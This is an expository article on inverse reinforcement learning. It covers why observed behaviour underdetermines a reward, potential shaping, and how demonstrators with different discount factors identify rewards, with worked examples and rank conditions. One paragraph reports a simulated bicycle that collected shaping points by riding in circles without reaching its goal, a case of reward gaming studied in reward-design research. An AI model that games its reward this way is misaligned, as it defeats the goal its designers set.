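# Inferring rewards from behaviour under different discount factors, deadlines and action sets

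## Why does watching one planner not reveal its reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. An observer records the agent's choices, assumes the agent makes them to collect some payoff over time, and searches for a payoff that would explain them. This reverses reinforcement learning, in which a designer specifies the payoff and an algorithm learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. Economists have long studied the same inference problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and find that they differ mainly in their purposes and their methods of computation and inference. Economists want to predict how people would respond to an untried policy, while engineers want to train machines from demonstrations.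 The largest application they know of is in Google Maps, which used 110 million recorded trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

Watching one planner does not reveal its reward because many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three early algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour and named this problem, degeneracy, as a key issue for all of them. Even someone who watched the agent forever, and so knew exactly how often it takes each action in each situation, would still face infinitely many candidate rewards.

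### States, actions and discounting

Both fields model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, with a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a transition matrix T_a for each action a. The matrix gives the probability T(s'|s,a) of moving from state s to state s' when the agent takes a. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function r(s,a) gives the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of what it would count for now. At γ = 0, the agent is myopic, meaning it considers only the reward from the present step.

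The demonstrator is the agent being observed. Its policy π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, and its value function v(s) is the discounted total payoff it expects from state s onward.

A workshop owner has one machine, which is either good or worn. Each day she either runs it, which leaves it worn the next morning, or repairs it, which leaves it good. Running earns 4 when the machine is good and 1 when it is worn, and a repair costs 1 either way. With γ = 0.9, her best plan is to run the good machine and repair the worn one. The good state then has a value of about 16.3 and the worn state about 13.7. When the machine is worn, repairing it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 16.3, or about 13.7, and running it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 13.7, or about 13.3. So she gives up 2 today to have a good machine tomorrow. An observer sees her repair the machine, but can't see how much she gives up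 or how much she expects to gain.

### Two models of how the demonstrator chooses

The calculation for the worn machine is an instance of a general quantity, the long-run value of an action:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s')

where the sum runs over the possible next states s'. An always-optimal demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q, so that v(s) is the maximum of Q(s,a) over the actions. This is the textbook planner, and it fits real data badly. As Rawat and Rust explain, one action is nearly always strictly best, so the model predicts the same choice every time the state recurs, whereas people and animals vary.

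A noisy-optimal demonstrator takes better actions more often, without always taking the best. In the machine-learning version it maximises the discounted sum of its payoffs plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of its policy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is larger the more evenly the policy spreads its choices. The number λ is the temperature. Solving this problem gives

v(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), summed over actions,

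π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ).

The log-odds of one action against another therefore equal the difference in their long-run values divided by λ. With λ = 1, an action whose long-run value is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Every action has positive probability, but as λ falls to 0, the demonstrator approaches one that always acts optimally.

Economists explain the randomness differently. In their model, the demonstrator chooses the best action, but in each period every action's payoff includes a shock that she sees and the observer does not. If the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for the largest of many random draws, the choice probabilities take the same form as with an entropy bonus. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when the scale and mean of the shocks match the entropy bonus, the two models produce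 the same policy and the same distribution of observed histories. No record of states and actions could therefore distinguish the models, so a result in one field about what can be inferred from such records also holds in the other.

### Every reward that fits the behaviour

How large is the set of rewards that fit a noisy-optimal demonstrator? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an exact answer. Take logarithms in the formula for the policy, which gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s). Write out Q and move the reward to one side:

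r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s')

The observer can learn the policy by counting how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, and the transition probabilities by counting which states follow. With unlimited observations, counting is enough as long as the demonstrator can get from any state to any other, because a noisy-optimal demonstrator eventually tries every action in every state. If the observer also knows λ and γ, the value function v is the only unknown on the right-hand side.

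The policy does not determine v, even though a demonstrator's values have to be consistent with its rewards. For any function v, we can use the formula to define r. Under this reward, the long-run value of each action, computed with the chosen v, is λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the equation for the value function gives v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because probabilities sum to 1. So the chosen v solves the planner's equation. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so v is the value function for this reward, and the observed π is the noisy-optimal policy. Kang traces the same result in economics to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

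Setting v = 0 gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). Under this reward, every state has the same value, so planning ahead gains nothing. A myopic demonstrator with this reward would behave exactly like the true demonstrator, however far-sighted the true one is. Cao and colleagues observe that many popular inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, those in the maximum-entropy family, implicitly assume that the demonstrator is myopic in this way.

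With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward function has |S||A| unknown entries. The policy gives the observer |A| − 1 independent numbers in each state, since the last probability follows from the others, for a total of |S|(|A| − 1). This leaves |S| free numbers, one for each state, which are the values v(s). The workshop has four unknown payoffs and two observed probabilities. A problem with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 unknowns and 400 observed values, which leaves 100 free numbers. Adding actions does not shrink this gap. Making the demonstrator myopic does not shrink it either, because at γ = 0 the observer still learns only the differences between actions within a state. Cao and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the existing identifiability results to general spaces, including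 continuous ones.

### Changes of reward that leave behaviour alone

The simplest member of this family is the **constant shift**. Adding 3 to every payoff in the workshop improves each action by the same amount, so the owner's behaviour doesn't change. At γ = 0.9 her values all rise by 30, which corresponds to a v that differs from the true one by a constant. The shift accounts for one of the |S| free dimensions. Observing policies can't rule it out, so the best attainable result is a reward identified up to a constant, meaning that every reward that fits the data is the true one plus a single number added everywhere.

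**Positive scaling** multiplies every payoff by the same positive number, such as 100 when converting dollars to cents. This does not change an always-optimal demonstrator's best action. With fixed λ, the conversion to cents would make a noisy-optimal demonstrator a hundred times more sensitive to differences in payoff. An observer can detect this change if they know λ. Otherwise, they cannot distinguish large payoffs from a low temperature.

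**Potential shaping** accounts for the rest of the freedom in v. It changes the reward by v(s) minus γ times the expected v of the next state, for any function v. Along a path through states s0, s1, s2, ..., the demonstrator collects an extra v(s0) − γv(s1), then γ(v(s1) − γv(s2)), and so on. Everything cancels except v(s0), which the demonstrator can't influence because it depends only on the starting state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced the idea in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* to work out which hints designers can safely add to a reward to speed up learning. They proved that positive scaling and shaping always preserve the optimal policy, and that any other change to the reward may change that policy unless one assumes more about the environment.

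Hints outside this class can encourage the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the example of a simulated bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its goal. If the bicycle also gains 3 points for each step towards the goal, with no penalty for steps away, a step forward and a step back together net 1 point, so it can keep gaining points by circling for ever. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle drove round its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Deducting 3 points for each step away turns the hint into a potential, so the bicycle no longer gains points by circling.

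What is safe for the designer is a nuisance for the observer. In the workshop, let the shaping function be −10 for the good machine and 0 for the worn one:

| State and action | True payoff | Shaped payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Good machine, run | 4 | −6 |
| Good machine, repair | −1 | −2 |
| Worn machine, run | 1 | 1 |
| Worn machine, repair | −1 | 8 |

An owner with the shaped payoffs receives a negative payoff whenever her machine is in good order and a large positive one for repairing a worn machine. At γ = 0.9, she behaves exactly like the owner with the true payoffs, whether both are always-optimal or both are noisy-optimal with the same λ.

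Two further ambiguities depend on the set-up. The first arises when the payoff can depend on the next state as well as on the present state and action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) allows this, and so admits **redistribution over next states**, which is any change that keeps the expected payoff of each action the same. For example, the planner values a fair-coin bet that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails the same as one that pays 5 either way. Redistribution also permits any payoff on a transition that never happens. This ambiguity disappears if the reward has the form r(s,a), as it does from here on, because r(s,a) is already the expected payoff.

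The other ambiguity is the **slack in actions never chosen**, which arises only for an always-optimal demonstrator. The workshop owner never repairs a good machine. The true payoff of doing so is −1, but she would still never do it if the payoff were −1,000, or anything up to about 1.6. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward has the same optimal actions exactly when some function of state, acting as a value function, equals the long-run value of every optimal action and exceeds that of every other action. These inequalities constrain the reward far less than the equations of the noisy-optimal model do. For noisy-optimal demonstrators, they prove that redistribution and shaping are the only ambiguities, given a known temperature. The result also holds for a close variant, which they call Boltzmann-rational, in which the demonstrator chooses noisily now but values the future as if it would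 choose perfectly from then on. In both models, how often the demonstrator takes an inferior action shows how inferior that action is.

### When the ambiguity matters

For some purposes, it doesn't matter that several rewards fit the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues compare each source of data with the intended use of the reward, and point out that there is no need to choose between the candidates if they all lead to the same result. For example, an engineer who wants a robot to do what a human did in the same factory can use any reward that fits the human's behaviour.

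Payoffs that fit every past choice can still lead to a wrong prediction when something changes. Suppose the workshop's repairs become unreliable and half of them leave the machine worn. On the true payoffs, an always-optimal owner should stop repairing, because running a worn machine forever is worth 10 and trying a repair first is worth only 9.35. On the shaped payoffs, a repair is worth about 36.6 and running the worn machine about 33.9, so an observer who had settled on them would predict that the owner will keep repairing.

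Economists know this problem from the Lucas critique, the argument that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so a model of their old rules predicts poorly. Cao and colleagues cite it as the reason to recover the specific reward and not just one that fits. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the world's highest and had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce CO₂ emissions. Such a forecast depends on having recovered the right preferences among all those that fit the data.

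When rewards depend on the next state, data from one environment may not constrain at all which actions are optimal under the learnt reward in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the two environments' transition probabilities differ, a reward can fit the original environment perfectly and still have any chosen function of state and action as its expected payoff in the new one.

One way to fill the gap, which Kang attributes to Magnac and Thesmar, is to assume that the payoff of one "anchor" action is known in every state, usually as 0. This supplies the |S| missing numbers, and the formula then gives the rest. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, since it rules out no pattern of behaviour. However, the choice of anchor can change what the recovered reward predicts, and the owner's behaviour does not show which anchor to use. If the analyst sets the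 payoff of a repair to 0 in both states of the workshop, the recovered reward is the true one plus 1 everywhere, because a repair's true payoff is −1 in both states, and the prediction about unreliable repairs is correct. If the analyst instead sets the payoff of running the machine to 0 in both states, the recovered reward fits the old behaviour just as well but wrongly predicts that the owner keeps repairing.

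### Watching several planners who share a reward

The proposal examined here is to observe more demonstrators instead of making such assumptions. A choice depends on both present payoff and future prospects, and watching one demonstrator doesn't reveal how much each contributes. Their relative contributions change among demonstrators who want the same things but discount the future at different rates, have different amounts of time left or have different actions available. The formula above must hold for every demonstrator with the same r, and a v that fits one may be impossible to reconcile with the behaviour of another.

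Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who sees a demonstrator in several well-chosen environments can recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to scaling and a shift. Cao and colleagues, who name them as forerunners, then proved that two noisy-optimal demonstrators with different discount factors or transition probabilities can be enough to identify a general r(s,a) up to a constant, under a condition on how the actions move the state. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) restated this as a condition on the rank of a matrix, which an analyst can compute, and extended it to any number of demonstrators.

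The method relies on the strong assumption that the demonstrators share exactly the same reward function. If their tastes differ even a little, it will attribute the difference to their value functions. The assumption is stronger than it seems when the environments differ. If people care about outcomes, changing the outcome probabilities changes the expected payoff of the same action in the same state, so r(s,a) differs between the environments even though tastes are the same. Varying only the discount factor avoids this problem, which is one reason to find it attractive.

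The observer must also know the transition probabilities, and the demonstrators must plan with those same probabilities. An owner who wrongly believes that repairs often fail would look like one who dislikes repairs. Finally, the observer must know how the demonstrators differ. For discounting, this means knowing each one's γ. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study demonstrators who share a reward but whose discount factors are unknown, and note that not knowing these factors enlarges the set of rewards that fit.

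## What does a second discount factor reveal?

A second discount factor helps because a change in reward that leaves behaviour the same at one discount factor usually alters it at another. Suppose two noisy-optimal demonstrators have the same reward function, transition probabilities and temperature, and the observer knows both policies and both discount factors, γ1 and γ2.

Yao and colleagues suggest that such pairs might be found in intensive care and among users of health apps. Intensive care teams differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator, and a more aggressive practice implies a smaller discount factor because it prioritises immediate changes in the patient's condition. Users of a health app may choose goals for the next year, for one to two years, or for longer. Yao and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the observer knows the discount factors, but the logic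 is easiest to follow under that assumption.

### Why shaping at one discount factor shows at another

Write T_a v for the expected v of the next state after action a, so that potential shaping at γ1 adds v − γ1 T_a v to the payoff. For a demonstrator who discounts at γ2, this splits into two parts:

v − γ1 T_a v = (v − γ2 T_a v) + (γ2 − γ1) T_a v

The part in brackets is shaping at γ2, so it has no effect on this demonstrator's behaviour. The other part is a bonus or penalty that depends on where the action is likely to lead, so it changes the demonstrator's behaviour if different actions lead to different expected values of v.

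Take two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch", both of which always work. Let v be 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. At γ = 0.9, shaping adds 0.1 to the reward for staying in state 1 and 1 to the reward for switching out of it. In state 2, it adds nothing to the reward for staying and −0.9 to the reward for switching. A demonstrator with γ = 0.9 behaves as before. In state 1, shaping adds 0.9 more to the reward for switching than to the reward for staying, but it also raises the value of being in state 1 at the next step by 1. Switching forgoes that increase, which is worth 0.9 after discounting, so the two effects cancel.

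A myopic demonstrator takes the gain and ignores the loss. With λ = 1, its log-odds of switching rise by 0.9 in state 1 and fall by 0.9 in state 2. Other discount factors give smaller effects. If the true payoffs are all 0, every demonstrator switches half the time, and the shaped payoffs change this as follows:

| Discount factor | Change in log-odds of switching, state 1 | Change in log-odds of switching, state 2 | Probability of switching in state 1 |
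|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.9 | −0.9 | 71% |
| 0.5 | +0.4 | −0.4 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.99 | −0.09 | +0.09 | 48% |

An observer who watched only the third demonstrator could not tell the shaped payoffs from the true ones. Watching any of the other three would be enough to tell them apart, though the last would require many observations.

### Recovering the workshop owner's payoffs

The same comparison recovers the payoffs in the workshop. Running the machine always leaves it worn and repairing it always leaves it good, so with λ = 1 the owner's log-odds of running over repairing are

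r(s,run) − r(s,repair) − γ[v(good) − v(worn)]

For a myopic owner the last term is zero. Her log-odds of running are 5 when the machine is good and 2 when it is worn, so she repairs a worn machine 12% of the time. An owner with the same payoffs and γ = 0.9 repairs it 52% of the time. Her log-odds of running are lower than the myopic owner's by the same amount in both states, about 2.085.

Since the two owners have the same payoffs, the whole gap must come from the future. It equals 0.9 times the difference in value between a good machine and a worn one, which is therefore about 2.32. This is the number that a single owner's behaviour could not supply. Set v(worn) to 0 and v(good) to 2.32, put them into the formula for the reward along with the far-sighted owner's policy, and the payoffs come out as follows:

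| State and action | Recovered payoff | True payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Good machine, run | 2.26 | 4 |
| Good machine, repair | −2.74 | −1 |
| Worn machine, run | −0.74 | 1 |
| Worn machine, repair | −2.74 | −1 |

Every entry in the inferred payoffs is 1.74 too low, but they are otherwise correct. An observer using them would therefore correctly predict that an always-optimal owner gives up on repairs once half of them fail. Inferring these payoffs required no anchor action. The shaped payoffs that explained the far-sighted owner so well earlier are now ruled out, because a myopic owner who had them would repair a good machine 98% of the time, while the real myopic owner does so less than 1% of the time.

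### The general condition

The workshop is small enough to solve by eye. For larger problems, Cao and colleagues define a property of the two demonstrators' decision problems that they call value-distinguishing. It allows the transition probabilities to differ as well as the discount factors. Take any two functions of state, u1 and u2, and suppose that

u1(s) − γ1 Σ T1(s'|s,a) u1(s') = u2(s) − γ2 Σ T2(s'|s,a) u2(s')

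for every state and every action. The pair of problems is value-distinguishing if this can happen only when u1 or u2 is constant. Each side of the equation is a shaping term, the left for the first demonstrator and the right for the second. The property therefore says that no change to the reward, apart from a constant shift, escapes both demonstrators at once.

They prove that when the property holds, the rewards that fit both policies, if any exist, differ only by a constant. The proof applies the earlier formula for the reward to each demonstrator. The two resulting expressions must be equal, which gives |S||A| linear equations in the 2|S| unknown values v1(s) and v2(s). Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions that satisfies the equation above. If only constants satisfy it, the equations determine v1 up to a constant, and the formula then determines the reward up to a constant.

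A condition on all possible functions is hard to check directly, and Rolland and colleagues point out that Cao and colleagues did not try to check it in their experiments. Rolland and colleagues turn the condition into a calculation of a matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent columns. For each action a, they place the matrix I − γ1 T1_a beside I − γ2 T2_a, where I is the identity matrix, and they stack the blocks for all the actions. The stack has 2|S| columns. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the stack's rank is 2|S| − 1, which is one less than the number of columns because the constant shift remains undetermined.

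This adds to the original theorem by showing that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so a failed check means that the ambiguity is real and not a weakness of the method. Rolland and colleagues also show that the result extends to other models of noisy choice. The rank condition stays the same if another smooth, strongly convex penalty on the policy replaces the entropy term, although the recovered reward changes.

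### When only the discount factor differs

If the demonstrators share the same transition matrices, the condition becomes simpler, and working it out shows where the information comes from. Compare the log-odds of action a against action b for the two demonstrators. Both sets of log-odds contain the same difference in immediate payoff, r(s,a) − r(s,b), so it drops out on subtraction. What remains is

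λ × (difference in log-odds) = (T_a − T_b) w, where w = γ1 v1 − γ2 v2

The left-hand side is observable, so the observer can learn how much the choice between a and b changes the expected next value of w, for every state and every pair of actions. This determines w up to the addition of a function of state whose expected next value is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes. We call the set of all such functions the action-independent subspace, K. It always contains the constants, since the expected value of a constant is that constant.

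With w in hand, the rest is quick. Setting the two versions of the reward formula equal gives the difference between the value functions, which we can call d:

d = v1 − v2 = T_a w − λ log(π1/π2)

The result is the same for every action a. Each state now has two equations, one for v1 − v2 and one for γ1 v1 − γ2 v2, in two unknowns. Their solution is

v1 = (w − γ2 d) / (γ1 − γ2)

If K contains only constants, the observer knows w up to a constant c. Adding c to w also adds c to d and adds c(1 − γ2)/(γ1 − γ2) to v1 in every state, which shifts the reward by a constant. If K contains anything else, adding it to w and following the same steps produces a different reward that fits both demonstrators equally well.

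The answer therefore depends on K, and Rolland and colleagues give a test for it. They choose any action a1, stack the differences T_a1 − T_a for all the other actions, and compute the rank of the resulting matrix. Two demonstrators with different discount factors identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this rank is |S| − 1. In the workshop, both rows of the repair matrix minus the run matrix are (1, −1), so the rank is 1, as required for two states. The difference between "stay" and "switch" has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so its rank is also 1.

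The test requires that, for every non-constant feature of the state, there is some state in which the demonstrator's choice affects that feature's expected value at the next step. A person's choices never show how much she values something she cannot influence at all.

The discount factors do not appear in the test, so if the policies are known exactly, a pair at 0.90 and 0.91 is as good as a pair at 0 and 0.9. If there is any error in the policies, the closer pair is much worse, because the last step divides by γ1 − γ2, which multiplies errors by 100 for that pair and by about 1.1 for the other. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that an observer who estimates policies from data needs the equations to be well conditioned, not just to have a unique solution.

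### The same condition for a reward that depends only on the state

Much of the early work on inverse reinforcement learning assumed that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. Cao and colleagues show when this assumption is enough to identify the reward, up to a constant, from a single demonstrator. The condition turns out to be the same one: K must contain only constants. Rolland and colleagues remark on the coincidence, and the equations explain it. If the action has no effect on the immediate payoff, one demonstrator's log-odds satisfy

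λ × (log-odds of a against b) = γ (T_a − T_b) v

This is the earlier equation with γv in place of w. The immediate payoff drops out of both comparisons, once by assumption and once by subtraction, leaving only future payoffs. The demonstrator must not be myopic, because at γ = 0 the right-hand side is always 0.

A second discount factor therefore serves the same purpose as assuming that the reward depends only on the state. This is a strong assumption because it rules out effort, fuel, fees and anything else that makes the reward depend on the action. Sometimes the behaviour contradicts it. In the workshop, a state-only reward would make the far-sighted owner equally likely to run a good machine and a worn one, because each action leads to the same next state from either. But she runs the good machine 95% of the time and the worn one 48% of the time, so no state-only reward fits. If one did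 fit, that would not prove the reward was state-only, because rewards that depend on the action would fit the same policy too.

Because of this connection, a simple check that Cao and colleagues give for state-only rewards also works for two discount factors. It applies when transitions are deterministic. Two states are linked if there is some state from which the demonstrator can choose to go to either of them. A function in K must take the same value at linked states, since otherwise the choice would affect its next value. K therefore contains only constants exactly when the links connect all the states, directly or through other states. Cao and colleagues extend this to random transitions, provided that each state offers as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states.

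### When no shared reward fits

Two noisy-optimal demonstrators can contradict the model, which one alone can never do. Their policies supply 2|S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, while a reward has |S||A| − 1, not counting an additive constant. When the rank condition holds, the difference, |S|(|A| − 2) + 1, is the number of restrictions the two policies must satisfy if they come from the same reward. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 301 restrictions.

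In the workshop, the only testable restriction is that the gap between the two owners' log-odds must be the same for a good machine as for a worn one. If the gap were 2 in one state and 1 in the other, the observer would know that some assumption had failed. The owners might have different tastes, or one of them might be wrong about what repairs do.

Passing this test is weaker evidence. Suppose that repairs cost the myopic owner 2 instead of 1, because she finds them unpleasant. Her log-odds of running rise by 1 in both states, so the gap between the owners is still the same in both, and the restriction holds. The observer would attribute the extra gap to the far-sighted owner's concern for the future. Up to a constant, the inferred payoffs would be 5.11 for running a good machine and −0.89 for repairing it, and 1 for running a worn machine and −2 for repairing it. These payoffs reproduce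 both owners' behaviour exactly, but they are not the true payoffs of either owner. More actions would bring more restrictions, but a difference in tastes that looks like a difference in foresight will satisfy all of them.

### A case where any two discount factors will do

In some settings the condition on K comes almost for free. Cao and colleagues work through one that goes back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost from an optimal way of controlling a system. The state S and the action A are now real numbers, such as the temperature of a room and the setting of its heater. The next state is

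S' = m + μ_s S + μ_a A + (σ + σ_s S + σ_a A) Z

where Z is random noise from a standard normal distribution and the other symbols are known constants. The payoff is a quadratic function of the state and the action, with six unknown coefficients: one each for s², sa, a², s and a, and a constant.

A noisy-optimal demonstrator draws its action from a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of the state, k1 s + k2, and whose variance is the same in every state. An observer can therefore learn only three numbers from one demonstrator (the slope, the intercept and the variance), but there are six unknowns. The three missing numbers are the coefficients of the value function, which is also quadratic. For instance, an observer can tell from the spread of the heater settings how heavily the demonstrator is penalised overall for extreme ones, but not how much of the penalty comes from the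 heating bill and how much from the discomfort of the temperatures that follow.

Cao and colleagues prove that a second demonstrator with any other discount factor resolves this up to a constant. The argument from K gives the same answer. The expected value at the next step of a quadratic function of state, b2 s² + b1 s + b0, contains the term b2(μ_a² + σ_a²)a², which depends on the action unless b2 is 0. Once b2 is 0, the only remaining term that involves the action is b1 μ_a a, so b1 must also be 0, leaving only the constant b0.

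This requires μ_a to be different from 0, meaning that the action must change the average next state. The short published proof omits this condition. If the heater affected only how much the temperature fluctuates, and not its average, then K would contain every linear function of temperature, and two discount factors would leave part of the payoff undetermined. The observer must also know in advance that the payoff is quadratic, which reduces the number of unknowns from infinitely many to six.

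### Numerical tests

Cao and colleagues tested their theorem on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions, with λ = 1. They first used gradient descent to search for a reward and a value function that would reproduce the policy of one demonstrator with γ = 0.95. The search, run from six random starting points, matched the policy almost perfectly but got the reward wrong. More data would not have helped, because the search already had the exact policy and transition probabilities.

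Cao and colleagues then added the policy of a second demonstrator with the same reward and γ = 0.25. From the same six starting points, the search consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors an order of magnitude smaller than before. They attribute the remaining error to the optimisation algorithm.

This checks the algebra more than it tests the method, and it covers a single environment. To link it to the theory, Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions and computed the rank for each. It was 35, the required 2|S| − 1, every time. Random numbers should give this result. When only the discount factor differs, the stacked differences for a problem of this size have 72 rows and 18 columns, and 72 random rows are very unlikely to leave any non-constant function in K. Environments of practical interest are not random, and their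 structure can make the test fail.

Rolland and colleagues' second, more structured example is a gridworld, a standard toy problem in which the demonstrator moves up, down, left or right on a square board, here with 100 cells. With some fixed probability, the demonstrator lands in a random neighbouring cell instead of the intended one, and a demonstrator who tries to walk off the board stays put. The reward depends on both the cell and the action: going up is free, while a step left costs 10, a step down 20 and a step right 30. When they varied only the discount factor, the rank condition held, and they recovered the whole reward up to a constant by solving the linear equations with least squares, without a search.

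The linking rule explains why the two discount factors were enough, and why this depended on the board having edges. The random part of the movement is the same for all four actions, so it cancels in the differences T_a − T_b and only the intended moves count. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, all four moves from an interior cell lead to cells of the opposite colour, so the choice between them links only cells of the same colour. These links join the black cells into one group and the white cells into another. Only at the edge of the board can the demonstrator choose between staying where it is and moving to a neighbour, which links a black cell to a white one. If the board wrapped around, so that walking off one side led back on at the other, those links would disappear and the two discount factors would no longer be enough.

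## When are two discount factors not enough?

Under the assumptions of the previous section, two discount factors leave part of the reward undetermined whenever the action-independent subspace K contains a non-constant function. Such a function is a feature of the state whose expected value at the next step does not depend on the demonstrator's action.

### What stays hidden at both discount factors

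The equations that Rolland and colleagues use to prove their rank test also give a formula for everything the two demonstrators fail to reveal. The two policies determine γ1 v1 − γ2 v2 only up to the addition of some function w in K. Write d for T_a w, which is the same for every action. Adding w changes v1 by (w − γ2 d)/(γ1 − γ2), and shaping at γ1 with this function changes the reward by

[w − (γ1 + γ2) d + γ1γ2 T_a d] / (γ1 − γ2)

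The invisible changes are exactly those produced in this way by some w in K. A constant w produces the usual constant shift. Each further independent function in K adds one more number that the observer cannot determine.

Only the last term of the formula depends on the action. If one demonstrator is myopic, γ1γ2 is 0 and that term vanishes, so the hidden change adds the same amount to every action in a state. A myopic demonstrator's log-odds directly give the differences between the actions' immediate payoffs in each state, so the only uncertainty left is how payoffs compare between states.

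### A world with three states

Cao and colleagues illustrate a result about deadlines with a world of three states, A, B and C. The same world also shows that two discount factors are not always enough. From A, the demonstrator can go to B or C. From B it can only go to A, and from C only to B.

The only choice is at A, and it links B to C. Nothing links A to either of them, so K contains the function w that equals 1 at A and 0 elsewhere. The demonstrator will be at A on the next step if it is at B now, and otherwise it won't, whatever it chooses. So d equals 1 at B and 0 elsewhere. Let the discount factors be 0.9 and 0.5. Any multiple of an invisible change is also invisible, so we can drop the division by γ1 − γ2. The formula then gives the changes in the second column below. The last two columns give the resulting change in the value of the next state, after discounting:

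| State and action | Change in payoff | Change in discounted future value, γ = 0.9 | Change in discounted future value, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, go to B | +1.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| A, go to C | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, go to A | −1.4 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| C, go to B | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

At A, the reward for going to B has risen by 0.45 relative to the reward for going to C, but B has become less valuable. The far-sighted demonstrator values B 0.5 less than before, which its discount factor of 0.9 turns into a loss of 0.45 at A. The other demonstrator values B 0.9 less, because it gives less weight to the improvement at A that follows, and its discount factor of 0.5 also turns this into a loss of 0.45. Both options at A therefore gain exactly 1 in long-run value for both demonstrators, so neither demonstrator changes its policy.

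A myopic third demonstrator's behaviour reveals the change, because it responds only to the immediate payoffs. With λ = 1, the change raises its log-odds of going to B by 0.45. If the true payoffs were all 0, it would go to B 61% of the time under the changed payoffs and 50% under the true ones.

Counting gives the same answer. This world has four payoffs, and each demonstrator supplies one number, its log-odds at A. With two demonstrators, the payoffs can still vary in two ways, by the constant shift and by the change in the table. A third demonstrator rules out the change in the table and leaves only the constant shift.

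In practice, the third discount factor needs to be far from the other two. With true payoffs of 0, a demonstrator with γ = 0.7 would change its log-odds by only about −0.02, lowering its probability of going to B by half a percentage point. An observer would need tens of thousands of recorded choices to detect this.

### How much each further discount factor adds

The same reasoning extends to any world. With three discount factors, a hidden change must be shaping at all three, which requires three functions u1, u2 and u3. In each state, a quadratic u(γ) = a0 + a1γ + a2γ² passes through their three values. Then u(γ) − γ T_a u(γ), minus the change in reward, is a cubic in γ that equals 0 at all three discount factors, so it is a multiple of (γ − γ1)(γ − γ2)(γ − γ3). Matching the coefficients of the powers of γ gives a function x for which T_a x and T_a(T_a x) are each the same for every action,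 so both x and T_a x lie in K.

Conversely, any x that meets both conditions gives a change that all three demonstrators miss. Writing y for T_a x and z for T_a y, the change is

x − (γ1 + γ2 + γ3) y + (γ1γ2 + γ1γ3 + γ2γ3) z − γ1γ2γ3 T_a z

If x is in K, the demonstrator cannot affect the expected value of x one step ahead. If T_a x is also in K, the demonstrator cannot affect the expected value of x two steps ahead either. In the three-state world, the indicator function of state A meets the first condition but not the second, because a demonstrator that starts at A is back there after two steps if it goes to B, but not if it goes to C.

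With n different discount factors, the hidden changes correspond to the features whose expected values the demonstrator cannot affect over the next n − 1 steps. Each discount factor that helps removes at least one dimension from the set of hidden changes, and once one doesn't help, no later one will. More than |S| discount factors therefore reveal nothing that |S| would not, but fewer may not be enough, since the three-state world needs all three.

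Assuming that the reward depends only on the state narrows down the reward exactly as much as one more discount factor would, provided that no demonstrator is myopic. The assumption rules out hidden changes that differ between actions, so the last term of the formula, which could otherwise depend on the action, must be the same for every action. With two discount factors, that requires d to lie in K, the same condition a third discount factor would have imposed. In the three-state world, the assumption rules out the change in the table, because that change adds different amounts to the two actions at A.

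### When a third discount factor adds nothing

Rolland and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under more than two discount factors adds no information if one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others, meaning that taking this action and then any other leads to the same distribution of states as taking them in the opposite order. In that case, any reward that fits behaviour under two discount factors also predicts behaviour correctly under every other one.

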